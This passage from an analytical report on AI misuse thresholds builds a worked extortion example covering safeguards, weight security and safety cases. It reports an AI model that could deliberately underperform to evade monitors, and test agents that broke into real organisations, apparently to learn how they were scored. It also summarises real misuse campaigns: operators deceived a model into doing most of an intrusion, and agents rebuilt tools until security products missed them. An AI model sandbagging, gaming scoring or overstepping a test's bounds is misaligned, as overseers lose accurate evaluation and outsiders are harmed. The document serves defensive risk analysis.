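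A model can meet OpenAI's definition of Critical through either of two conditions. OpenAI's summary of the Astra finding corresponds to the first, which is finding and exploiting unknown flaws without a person guiding each step. It would be more alarming for the extortion group to have a model that met the second, which is executing a new kind of attack from only a general goal. A working exploit is most useful to someone who knows what to do after getting in, but the group wouldn't need that knowledge if the model needed only the instruction "get this company's files".

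The published scores also reflect the restricted access given to security specialists, not the default product. This is the right way to measure a capability, since safeguards can fail, but the Critical verdict is therefore not an estimate of what an ordinary customer could do.

A model can reach the top level in one field and not in another. The technology site Notebookcheck reported that Astra remained at High for biology and chemistry. That puts it in roughly the same position as Opus 5.5, above a threshold for less skilled people and known weapons but below one for new threats. However, the companies' definitions differ too much to treat the results as equivalent.

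Judging a model to be below a threshold assumes that tests show its full ability, and this assumption is becoming harder to check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in adversarial tests where the company pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without detection. This doesn't show that Astra hid anything in its ordinary evaluations. OpenAI's framework has testers either find a method that overcomes such underperformance or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability. If they assume an upper limit, the threat profile should use it in the calculation, even if no test has shown the model reaching it.

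### A borderline result for the criminal group

Under the calculation above, the developer should act if the model gives the criminal group at least a 43% chance of succeeding at step 3. Suppose the developer runs a trial in which 23 teams of five use the model, and nine teams reach the files. The success rate is 39%, just below the threshold.

The result doesn't show that the model is below the 43% limit. With so few teams, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 59%. If the true chance of success were exactly 43%, nine or fewer teams would succeed in 44% of such trials, so a developer that accepted this result as grounds for release would release a model at the limit almost half the time.

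The developer could set a lower warning level. To miss a model at the 43% limit no more than 5% of the time, it would have to treat six or more successes as a warning. But if the model gave no help and the true chance of success stayed at 20%, six or more teams would still succeed in about 31% of trials. Only a larger trial can reduce both missed warnings and false alarms at once. The developer should choose the warning level before the trial, for the same reason it should choose the threshold then.

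With nine successes, it is sensible to judge the threshold "possibly reached" and run more tests. OpenAI similarly treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may later achieve. It also begins work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision.

A safeguard can be worth adopting even when the risk is below the threshold. A 39% chance at step 3 would add about $16.5 million of harm a year. The $5 million safeguard from the earlier break-even example prevents half of the added harm, which would save about $8 million, so the developer should adopt it even if the true chance is exactly 39%. The $20 million limit is the most harm the developer will accept, and the developer should still reduce harm below that limit when doing so saves more than it costs.

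It would be much less clear whether the model meets OpenAI's High cyber threshold. The group needs the model's help to get through the network, but its five members still direct the attack, so the model hasn't automated the whole operation. It has removed a bottleneck for them, but the number of attacks in the example hasn't risen. Whether the practice network counts as "reasonably hardened" is also debatable. The added harm is more than 10,000 times smaller than the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A developer could reasonably conclude that the model is below High but still exceeds the developer's own limit for ordinary extortion, so the developer needs a separate threshold for this profile.

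### What the law requires

Laws in California, New York and the EU describe scenarios and harm in more detail than they describe attackers. Zhang observes that governments have so far mostly enforced transparency about these risks and have not prescribed particular technical measures.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show how they comply with the AI Act, goes furthest. Signatories write scenarios for each systemic risk and set "risk tiers" for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and defined by model capabilities, though signatories may add risk estimates and other measures. At least one tier must be one that the model hasn't reached. When a scenario involves misuse, the developer's testers must put at least as much skill and effort into elicitation as the relevant actors could. To do this properly, the developer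 has to decide who those actors are. The code leaves that choice to the developer and sets no budget or level of skill.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines the harm as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. It also lists the kinds of conduct that count. One is expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The law does not specify who receives that help. Another is a model acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or conduct that would amount to a crime such as extortion or theft.

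The criminal group would probably fall outside this definition for two reasons. Its members direct the model, and each extortion causes only about $1 million of harm. Even 1,000 separate extortions would not count as a catastrophic risk, because the law considers damage from a single incident. A developer could therefore comply with SB 53 without profiling such a group.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely. Like that law, it regulates catastrophic risk without requiring developers to describe an attacker.

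OpenAI addresses its legal duties in California and Europe in its Frontier Governance Framework, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework. California's thresholds for catastrophic risk, 50 people and $1 billion, are far below the thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars in the Preparedness Framework, so a risk can be legally catastrophic without meeting OpenAI's own definition of "severe". A reader who sees a model described as below High should check which standard the description refers to.

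### Vague terms and room for judgement

Critics argue that loose wording lets developers decide what a threshold means after they have seen the results. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 framework, says the framework is generally silent on how sure OpenAI must be about its safeguards and concludes that it isn't much of a commitment. The Michael Dukakis Institute, commenting on Astra, credits OpenAI with unusually good disclosure but objects that the company set the "Critical" threshold on its own scale and does its own assessment. Outsiders can't tell how the level compares with another developer's.

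OpenAI's restatements of its own levels give this criticism some support. Under the framework, a model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes High as the ability to develop working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or to assist meaningfully with complex, stealthy intrusions. The second description sounds stricter about the targets ("well-defended" rather than "reasonably hardened") but is looser about the model's role ("assist" rather than "automate"). A model that coached the extortion group through a difficult network might count as High only under the second description. OpenAI may have meant only to summarise the definition in plainer language, but a tester would still need to know which version to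 apply.

Loosely worded thresholds can also be applied cautiously. OpenAI's first condition for Critical refers to "many" hardened critical systems and flaws "of all severity levels". Its public account of Astra describes successful attacks on one hardened browser and one hardened operating system in expert-led tests, along with benchmark results. OpenAI could have argued that two systems were not "many", but it classified the model as Critical.

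OpenAI's handling of the consequences is easier to criticise. In April 2025, the company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, and committed to halting further development of such a model until it had specified suitable safeguards. By the time it classified Astra, it had paused some training, introduced new controls and described them publicly, but it had not yet updated the framework. Outsiders therefore had no settled standard, written before Astra, for judging whether the safeguards were enough.

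There is also a good case for judgement, because test scores can't reveal every flaw in a test. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews results internally, weighs the scores alongside other evidence, such as the soundness of the test methods, and can ask for deeper investigation. A rigid rule would have required reviewers to take Astra's perfect public score at face value, even though the company suspected contamination. Rigid wording can also make a threshold too narrow. If a threshold specified exactly five criminals with $10,000, it would be absurd for a developer to use it to ignore six criminals with $12,000.

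Schuett and colleagues want NIST's definition of a dual-use foundation model to stay somewhat ambiguous, because the ambiguity reflects real uncertainty about which models pose serious risks. But they also ask for lists of cases that are clearly inside or outside the definition. They warn that unclear terms may make some companies overly cautious, so vagueness doesn't always favour the developer.

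The same approach would suit thresholds. The developer can keep a general term such as "small criminal group" and attach a full profile of one group that definitely counts, with a beginner and a syndicate as comparisons. It can state the baseline, the warning score and who makes the decision before testing starts. If the reviewers later depart from the warning score, they should publish the reason and say whether they would have accepted it for a result on the other side of that score. For example, if they dismiss nine successes because the practice network was too easy, they should be equally willing to dismiss five failures on a network that was too hard.

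## Choosing safeguards and access rules from threat profiles

A developer whose model crosses the criminal group's threshold can still release it if safeguards bring the added harm back under the $20 million limit. The safeguards needed depend on the actor as much as on the model. An identity check might deter five fraudsters who are afraid of prison, but it won't deter a state, because a state can issue its own passports.

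### Which actors each safeguard stops

NIST warns that safeguards vary widely in effectiveness and that developers should have evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it. The table gives rough judgements, not test results, for the main kinds of safeguard.

| Safeguard | Stops | Barely slows |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals: the model declines harmful requests | Beginners who ask openly | Patient people who keep trying; anyone who can retrain the model |
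| Classifiers: separate programs check requests and answers, and block harmful ones | Actors who need many answers on an obviously harmful subject | Actors whose requests look like ordinary work |
| Identity checks | People who fear arrest; banned users trying to return | People with a clean record; states and criminals with false papers |
| Account monitoring: the developer looks for suspicious patterns over weeks | Groups that need long, repeated help | Actors who need only a few answers |
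| Restricted access: only vetted customers get the riskiest functions | Most people outside the vetted organisations | Insiders at those organisations, and hackers who break into them |
| Weight security: protecting the model's trained parameters, or weights, from theft | Amateurs and opportunists; syndicates, at greater expense | The most capable states |
| Measures outside the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA | Actors who still need the screened material, whichever model they use | Actors who already have it |
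| Withholding release | Everyone except employees and thieves | Actors who can use a similar model from a rival |

Refusals and classifiers both judge the content of a request, which works best when the content is plainly harmful. Cybersecurity requests often aren't plainly harmful, because a network's owner and a thief can use the same program to look for weaknesses. NIST expects that developers can't block all such misuse without also blocking some legitimate work. Account monitoring adds context, since a pattern over several weeks can reveal more than a single request, but security researchers can produce suspicious patterns too.

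Screening outside the model addresses a different part of the misuse pathway. The radicalised researcher in Zhang's taxonomy already knows the biology, so model refusals withhold little that this person needs, but a DNA supplier can still reject an order. NIST suggests that AI developers help suppliers by attaching signed digital certificates to designs, recording each design's origin and the user's intended use. It also suggests working with centres that distribute biological samples and laboratories that run experiments for remote customers.

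Zhang reports that no single safeguard has proved sufficient, so developers combine several, hoping that each will catch what the others miss. If refusals and classifiers each stop 80% of harmful attempts, and their failures are independent, only 4% of attempts get through both. But an attempt may get past the refusals because it looks innocent, in which case the classifier will probably miss it too, and the share that gets through could be close to 20%. A developer gains more by adding a layer that checks something else, such as the customer's identity.

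### NIST's use profiles and access tiers

NIST sorts a model's chemical and biological abilities into three "use profiles" and suggests stricter access for each. A use profile describes the balance of good and bad uses of an ability. It isn't a threat profile, because it doesn't describe an attacker.

| Use profile | Meaning | Example | Suggested access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed dual-use | Many legitimate uses, some potential for misuse | Reviewing literature and planning experiments | Basic identity check and monitoring |
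| High-impact dual-use | Important legitimate uses, serious potential for harm | Troubleshooting laboratory work | Proof of affiliation with an institution as well, and closer monitoring |
| Predominantly harmful | Very few legitimate uses | Getting around the screening of DNA orders | Highly restricted, with continuous monitoring and strong security |

Most users, such as a student who wants a summary of published papers, need to show only some identification under these tiers. Users have to prove where they work only if they want help with hands-on laboratory experiments.

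The weakness is in the middle tier. Proof of affiliation stops the lone beginner, who has no institution, but the radicalised researcher works in a university laboratory and would pass. For that actor, the developer depends almost entirely on the closer monitoring. NIST says that mapping abilities onto the stages of a misuse pathway may be more useful than treating them as standalone tasks. The researcher illustrates this, because a request for help that is routine for one actor can supply the missing step for another.

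NIST drew up the three profiles for chemistry and biology, but they can be extended to extortion. Searching a large collection of files is mixed dual-use. Finding and exploiting software flaws is high-impact, since defenders need to do it too. Advice on hiding ransom money from the police has almost no legitimate use.

### Access by customer in 2026

Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release because of cybersecurity concerns and restricted access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Zhang cites this as an example of what can happen when a model crosses a high threshold.

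NIST's draft had already given a reason for this kind of staged release. If verified organisations get early access to a model that is good at finding flaws, they can fix some flaws before attackers look for them. NIST adds that many organisations are slow to install fixes and that some old systems can no longer receive them. A three-month head start is enough for a bank that updates its software every week, but it doesn't help a hospital whose scanner runs on software the maker no longer supports.

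Anthropic later released one model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. A capability threshold can't distinguish between them because they share the same underlying model. Their risk estimates should differ, however, because the two versions have different safeguards and are available to different people. Someone who stole the weights could bypass either set of safeguards, so security against theft has to be strong enough for the model without any.

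OpenAI made a similar distinction within Astra. It planned to give only a small group of testers the full cyber capabilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), described plans to widen access and loosen the cyber restrictions through a programme called Daybreak.

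This vetting should work well against the extortion group, which has no security business to show. It works less well against a syndicate that breaks into companies for a living, because it can break into a vetted company and use its account. Suppose each vetted organisation has a 1% chance per year of losing control of its account. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 39% with 50 organisations and over 99% with 500. Vetted customers face the fewest refusals, so the developer should check how well each one protects its account before granting access, and then monitor those accounts more closely than any others.

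### Weight security and the OC3 argument

All of these access rules depend on the model staying on the developer's computers. People with access to the weights can remove most safeguards, as Google DeepMind (2025) noted when it added recommended security levels to its framework.

Strong security is expensive and slows down research, so a developer has to decide which thieves to defend against. Google DeepMind uses the threat profile to decide. It judges that the people who would gain most from help with biological or chemical weapons are unlikely to threaten the model weights as seriously as an OC3 group, such as a crime syndicate. NIST similarly says in its draft that developers may not need the highest security for weights unless their threat assessment identifies sophisticated actors with ample resources.

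This argument has considerable merit. A lone beginner who needs a chatbot to explain laboratory technique won't be able to steal a model from Google. The states that could steal one have their own scientists, so they gain less from its help. They would also probably keep a stolen model secret, so beginners wouldn't get access to it.

The argument wrongly assumes that the thief and the user are the same person. A data-extortion syndicate can already make money from stolen weights by threatening to publish them. If the developer refuses to pay and the syndicate publishes the weights, the lone beginner can download the model. Suppose a syndicate has a 2% chance per year of stealing the weights and publishes them in half of such cases, while beginners have a 0.01% chance per year of stealing them (the numbers are invented). Beginners are then 100 times as likely to get the model through the syndicate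 as by stealing it themselves. The developer should therefore defend against the most capable actor who might pass the weights on, even if that actor has no interest in biology.

Insiders are another problem, since an employee with access to the weights may need hardly any money or skill. Theft is also a concern for cyber misuse because, as NIST points out, people who want a model for hacking may be willing and able to hack the developer to get it.

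Google DeepMind has since raised its standard. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that earlier versions recommended RAND's Security Level 2 for misuse risks. RAND's security levels match its numbered levels of attacker, so Level 2 is meant to stop OC2. The April 2026 version recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, including background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team, simulated attacks by well-funded adversaries and round-the-clock incident response. These additions close much of the gap. The OC3 argument still offers a reasonable case against paying for protection from the most capable states when the worry is amateur weapon-makers.

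The new version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also has an exception, under which security below the recommended level can be adequate if it matches or exceeds the security that other companies give to similar models. This makes sense in terms of marginal risk, because a thief who finds one company's security too strong can try to steal a similar model from another. But if every company applied the rule, none would have a reason to improve first. The framework acknowledges that some mitigations lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

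### Arguing that the safeguards are enough

A developer still has to show that its chosen safeguards work well enough. It can do this with a safety case, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), quoting the UK Ministry of Defence, defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In an *inability* case, the developer argues that the model can't give dangerous help. If the model can, the developer needs a *control* case, in which it argues that safeguards keep that help from the people who would misuse it.

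In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) present a safety case for an imaginary developer's hosted assistant. The threat actor is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The central idea is to measure how much the safeguards delay this person, then use that delay to update the risk estimate.

First, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the pathway. A red team tries to get useful answers to them, and the developer records how long each member takes. The developer doesn't enforce account bans, because they would keep interrupting this work. Instead, it tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, and experts adjust that time for illegal methods that the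 testers can't use.

The developer then estimates an actor's chance of success after a given amount of time, with the unprotected model and with no model, and how long actors are willing to keep going. In simplified form, the safeguards shift the first of these curves:

*chance with safeguards after (t + delay) = chance with the unprotected model after t*

To illustrate with the extortion example, suppose the unprotected model triples the groups' overall chance of success, as in the earlier estimate, and so adds $35 million of harm a year. Suppose also that groups differ in how many days they will spend on one company, and that safeguards use up ten of those days. All the figures are invented.

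| Days a group will spend | Share of groups | Chance with no model | With the unprotected model | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 30 | 25% | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Average | | 0.043 | 0.130 | 0.068 |

A group willing to spend 20 days loses ten of them to the safeguards, so it does only as well as a group that spends ten days with the unprotected model. Over 400 attempts at $1 million each, the added harm falls from $35 million to about $10 million, half the developer's limit. If the delay were five days, the added harm would be about $21.5 million, and the safeguards would not be enough to keep it under the limit.

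The ten-day groups in the table simply give up on the model and do as well as they would have without it. The formula of Clymer and colleagues would leave them with no chance at all, because it assumes that actors keep making the same requests however long the safeguards take to evade. (The paper also has a slip in its formula for risk without an assistant, which uses the success curve for the unprotected one. Taken literally, this would mean that a model with safeguards could never add any risk.)

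The table assumes that the safeguards delay a group by ten days for every company it targets. If a group's method of bypassing them still works for the second company of the year, the delay applies to only half the attempts, and the added harm is about $22.5 million, which is over the limit. If somebody publishes a method that works for everyone, the added harm returns to $35 million. The imaginary developer therefore pays people who report such methods, buys the methods on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay, and retrains its safeguards every 24 hours.

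The same risk is why the developer keeps testing after release. It promises to keep its red team working and, if the estimate is heading for the threshold, to correct the deployment within a month, restricting access if necessary. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards, and the risk took three months to cross the threshold. But they used example parameters and a slow kind of attack. Extortion groups need at most a month for each company, so losses would start to climb within weeks, and the developer would need to react faster.

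The safety case breaks the main claim into smaller ones that people can dispute separately. These include claims that the requests are representative, that the red team is more capable than the novices and well paid for succeeding, and that the model behaves in tests as it will after release. Clymer and colleagues supported the last claim partly by arguing that language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. OpenAI has since found that Astra could underperform without detection when pushed to do so, so a developer in late 2026 would need a better argument.

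Another of the claims is that the model adds risk only by helping novices along one pathway. This is false in the extortion example, since the syndicate gains too. A delay that stops impatient fraudsters may hardly matter to ten professionals with several months, so the developer needs a separate estimate for each profiled actor. Clymer and colleagues also say such a case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, or when there are many routes to it. They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that combining many cautious assumptions could make developers "cry wolf".

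### Releasing the weights

Publishing a model's weights removes five of the eight safeguards in the first table: classifiers, identity checks, account monitoring, restricted access and weight security. Refusals last until someone retrains the model to comply. Measures outside the model still work, and filtering dangerous material out of the training data still helps to some extent. But NIST warns that a model may infer some of the missing information from related material, and anyone with the weights can train it on the rest. NIST also lists training methods intended to make safeguards harder to remove, but doesn't say how well they work.

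The developer of an open-weight model therefore can't make a control case. It has to either show that the model can't give dangerous help even after skilled people have retrained it, or argue that the benefits outweigh the harm. OpenAI tried to show the first in its study of gpt-oss. Google DeepMind's framework allows the second as a reason to release weights, but gives no method for weighing benefits against harm.

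Open release lets researchers study the model closely, prevents any single company from controlling it, and lets defenders use it to check their own systems. Zhang doubts that it will help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because an attacker needs only one successful exploit while a defender has to guard every route. Zhang also cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage in the short term.

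An open-weight developer's strongest reply is that the marginal risk of its release is limited to the harm done before someone else publishes an equally capable model. Zhang cites estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If someone else will publish an equally capable model in nine months, releasing this one brings the harm forward by nine months, which in the extortion example means about $26 million in total. That argument is fair for a mid-ranked developer, but harder for the leading open-weight developer to make, because its own release may be what the others are trying to match.

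Zhang notes that government bodies recognise restrictions on open release as one of the strongest safeguards, but that nobody has settled what should trigger them. Competition discourages any single developer from holding back, and holding back requires more confidence in test results than current methods can give. Developers cannot recall weights once they are published, so uncertainty should count against release more than it does for a hosted model. NIST suggests first offering the model as a hosted service and watching what happens before publishing the weights. It also suggests leaving a margin of safety between the risk a developer estimates before release and the risk it anticipates in the real world, because people may later find new ways to misuse the model or get around its safeguards. The margin should be wider for more severe or less certain risks.

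### Costs to legitimate users

Safeguards mostly affect honest people because they far outnumber criminals. Suppose a million people use the model's coding tools, including 1,000 criminals from the 200 extortion groups. A classifier that catches 90% of the criminals and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 900 criminals and 9,990 honest users. Banning everyone it flags would punish about eleven innocent people for each criminal. NIST suggests using cheap automated checks first and then having people confirm the results. This reduces mistakes, but it means that employees read customers' conversations.

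Identity checks are easier to justify when they apply to fewer people. If a check takes $20 worth of each user's time and trouble, checking all one million users costs $20 million a year, which is most of the $25 million of harm that the ten-day delay prevents. Checking only the 50,000 users who want the riskier functions costs $1 million.

Some drawbacks of restricted access are harder to measure. Large companies can prove that they have a security team, but a dental practice can't, and automation may make small businesses like it worth attacking. If only vetted organisations can use the best defensive tools, the least protected victims will have to wait until somebody builds those tools into a product they can buy.

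### Safeguards for the criminal group

The different actors in the extortion example call for different safeguards.

| Actor | What would work best | What would do little |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | Monitoring over several weeks; identity checks | Refusals alone |
| Beginner working alone | Refusals and classifiers | Weight security, except against a leak |
| Group with a paid insider | Limits on what the victim's employees can open and copy | Safeguards against break-ins |
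| Group that runs its own model | Withholding the weights; better defences at companies | Everything on the developer's service |
| Syndicate | Vetted access; limits on the volume of use | Withholding basic advice |

The main group needs help with initial access and then with moving through the network, probably over many sessions. That gives the developer time to notice a pattern, and people who fear prison have good reason to avoid a service that records their names. The syndicate mainly wants to attack more companies, so capping automated work would hinder it more than refusing to explain things.

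A sensible arrangement would have three levels of access. Everyone could use the model to write, program and search their own files, subject to refusals and monitoring. Customers who wanted help testing a network's security would have to prove their identity. Only vetted organisations that could show they had the owner's permission would get a version able to carry out steps 2 to 4 by itself. The developer would keep the weights private and protect them against syndicates and insiders.

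The ten-day delay in the worked example would be too short for this arrangement, because the added harm would exceed the limit if groups reused one successful method. A fifteen-day delay would cut the added harm to about $2.5 million if groups had to start again with each company, and to just under $19 million if the same method worked twice. The developer should aim for at least fifteen days, and restrict access at once if it sees any sign that a method is spreading between groups.

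## Checking profiles against real misuse and revising them

Before release, everything in the criminal group's profile is either an assumption or a measurement from a practice network. Once real criminals have the model, the developer can check its predictions against what they do. Much of the evidence comes from reports that AI companies publish about misuse of their own services.

### How companies produce misuse reports

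According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company finds suspicious activity through detection software, its enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Investigators work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. Anthropic then bans the accounts, uses what it learned to improve its safeguards, and shares some findings with governments, other companies and the public. OpenAI and Google publish similar reports about their own services.

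The company can see the attacker's requests to the model, which a victim's investigators usually can't. These requests show which steps the attacker gave to the model and where the attacker got stuck. They often reveal the goal too, since a spy and an extortionist look for different files. They reveal much less about what happened to the victim, so some details in the reports are only the attackers' claims.

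Investigators used to estimate an attacker's skill from the quality of the attack, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, argues that sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an operation. An amateur with a good model can leave much the same evidence as a professional. Developers scoring an actor's knowledge should therefore look at what the actor asked and which mistakes they failed to notice.

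### Who is missing from the reports

An attacker appears in a company's misuse report only if they used that company's model, the company detected them, and it chose to publish the case. Suppose 100 extortion groups use a service, 80 of them careless and 20 careful, and the company catches half of the careless groups and a tenth of the careful ones. It will catch 42 groups, only two of them careful. A developer that read the report as a survey would conclude that about 5% of the groups were careful, instead of 20%. Groups that run an open-weight model on their own machines won't appear in the report at all.

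Anthropic says it picked its 2026 cases for being the most notable and novel, and that they aren't typical misuse. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to match to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, so users who did little before the ban are probably underrepresented. The share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also conclude that the number of such actors is growing, but a rising share in a selected sample is weak evidence for that.

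A developer can partly correct for the users it misses by measuring its detection rate. NIST advises developers to test their misuse detection periodically, including with red teams. If staff posed as careless and careful extortion groups, the company might catch 50% of the careless ones and 10% of the careful ones. If it had also detected 40 real careless groups and 2 real careful ones, it could estimate that there were 80 careless groups and 20 careful ones in total. Two detections are too few for a reliable estimate, and staff may not behave like criminals, but even a rough detection rate is better than assuming that the company catches everyone.

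Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models. Its safeguards may have worked, or it may have missed some misuse. The same test would help to interpret such findings.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies, and that investigators confirmed a handful of break-ins. Anthropic estimates that its model, Claude, did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from studying a network to attacking it, and decided which data to take.

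In one typical sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. At ten minutes for every four hours of the model's work, one person could in principle supervise about two dozen intrusions at once.

A profile written before release could easily have described this actor correctly, as a state with money, experts and patience. But it would probably have understated the model's relevance, because such a state already employs people who can do every step. A test of whether experts learned anything new from the model might have found little, since the group mainly gained labour. The developer would have needed to test the whole chain of steps as one continuous task and count the hours of human work the model saved. A profile that listed custom-built hacking tools would also have been wrong, because the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source ones.

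The model often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. These errors are a nuisance for state hackers but could be a serious obstacle for five fraudsters, who might not recognise them. GTG-1002 therefore shows that a model could carry out most of an attack for experts, but it is weaker evidence about what a model could do for beginners.

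The operators had misled the model about the purpose of the work, and each task looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic eventually noticed the sustained activity, which is a reason to monitor accounts over time.

### Misuse reports from 2026

The case closest to the extortion example is GTG-50014. This is Anthropic's name for several clusters of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. In one attack, these suspected affiliates went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

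These attackers are closer to the experienced syndicate than to the five fraudsters. The syndicate's profile correctly treats extra victims as the main danger, but it counts one break-in as one success, so it would have greatly underestimated the harm from an attack that reached 200 organisations. It also assumes that criminals use their own accounts. The attackers stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks, at the victim's expense, to attack others. An identity check on the account holder would have found a genuine company.

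Anthropic also describes GTG-20006, an espionage group it links to Russia, which targeted more than 20 organisations. The group used AI at every stage. Its agents checked whether security products recognised its tools and, if so, rebuilt the tools until they went undetected. A profile would probably have identified the actor and its goals but treated the victims' defences as fixed. If an attacker can adapt to a new defence within hours, an estimate of its chance of success based on last month's defences will soon be too low.

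Beginners can also do harm by supplying tools to others. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who used AI to make ransomware and then sold it. CyberScoop notes that the 2026 cases include an "exploit foundry" run by Chinese undergraduates. A profile of a beginner who works alone and attacks one company at a time would leave out the customers, some of whom may be much better at extortion than the person who made the tool.

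About two-thirds of the 832 accounts used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a victim's network (step 3 for the extortion group). This fits the cost estimates by Rodriguez and colleagues, in which preparing the attack tools was the most frequent bottleneck. In Guru and colleagues' risk score, users' technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the other parts, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation.

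That score can't serve as a probability in a risk estimate. It adds up ratings of the actor, the model's contribution and the impact, so that a case with no known victim still gets attention. Counting techniques would not have singled out GTG-1002 either, because it used about as many ATT&CK techniques as dozens of medium-risk actors, yet it received the maximum score of 100. Guru and colleagues attribute its higher score to the way it connected the steps through an agent, for which ATT&CK has no entry.

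Some attacks in 2026 involved no malicious user. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR concluded in its August investigation that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring worked. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. A threat profile starts from a human attacker's motive, money and patience, so it can't cover these cases. Banning users would not have prevented them either. Developers need a separate analysis of what a model might do without instructions, and tests that keep it contained.

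### Triggers and ownership

NIST tells developers to update their risk estimates as they learn about a model's real impact and as society becomes more or less vulnerable, but it doesn't set a schedule. A workable plan would list the events that should prompt developers to review a profile and what to change first after each one.

| Trigger | What to change first |
|---|---|
| A real case fits no profile | Add a profile and find out why the list missed it |
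| An actor gets past its bottleneck | The chance of success at each step, and the choice of step to test next |
| A ready-made tool replaces a specialist | The tools that testers use, and the profiles of weaker actors |
| Companies' defences improve or decline | The baseline and the risk estimate |
| A rival releases a similar model | The baseline for marginal risk |
| A way around the safeguards spreads | Access to the model, then the estimate of how long safeguards delay an attacker |
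| Six months pass without a trigger | Whatever has gone out of date |

Each profile should have a named owner outside the team launching the model, because the launch team has an incentive to conclude that nothing has changed. Threat investigators supply the evidence, the owner revises the profile, and a second person checks the revision. The owner also needs authority to reopen decisions about release or access.

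When developers revise a threat profile, they should also revise the tests and thresholds based on it. Anthropic says its investigators' findings lead to improvements in classifiers, policies and product safeguards, but doesn't mention threat profiles or tests. A developer that updated only its safeguards would block the method it had just seen, but would test its next model against an outdated profile of criminals.

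How quickly the owner revises a profile should depend on how quickly the crime unfolds. For extortion, the owner should decide within days whether to restrict access, even if the full revision takes several weeks. NIST suggests drills for misuse that requires a quick response.

### Comparing estimates with outcomes

Suppose the developer in the extortion example predicted 20 successful extortions in the year after release and expected 40% of them to be reported. It should then see about eight reports. If 16 arrive, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a true average of eight would produce 16 or more in less than 1% of years.

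The developer still wouldn't know which part of its estimate was wrong. There may be twice as many groups, each group may attack twice as often, or twice as many attempts may succeed. The prediction may also have been right, if 80% of victims now report the crime. The developer can investigate these possibilities only if it recorded a figure for each quantity before release, so it should keep every dated version of a profile instead of overwriting it.

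Predictions about a model's abilities should also be separate from predictions about how people will use them. Before GTG-1002, Anthropic's evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling every six months, and it expected them to keep improving. It was still struck by how quickly attackers used them at scale. This surprise would not have made a forecast of test scores wrong, because such a forecast doesn't cover how many attackers will adopt the model.

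### Revising the criminal group's profile

Suppose a new misuse report shows that small fraud groups with no hackers now use ready-made software to automate initial access, which is the criminal group's bottleneck. This is plausible because Anthropic says publicly available agent frameworks now reproduce much of the set-up behind GTG-1002. The developer might revise the profile as follows (the new chance and the time saved are invented).

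| Part of the profile | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prior domain knowledge | P2 | P2: the members have learned nothing new |
| Technical sophistication | S1 | S1, but with software that connects a model to hacking tools |
| Chance of success at step 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
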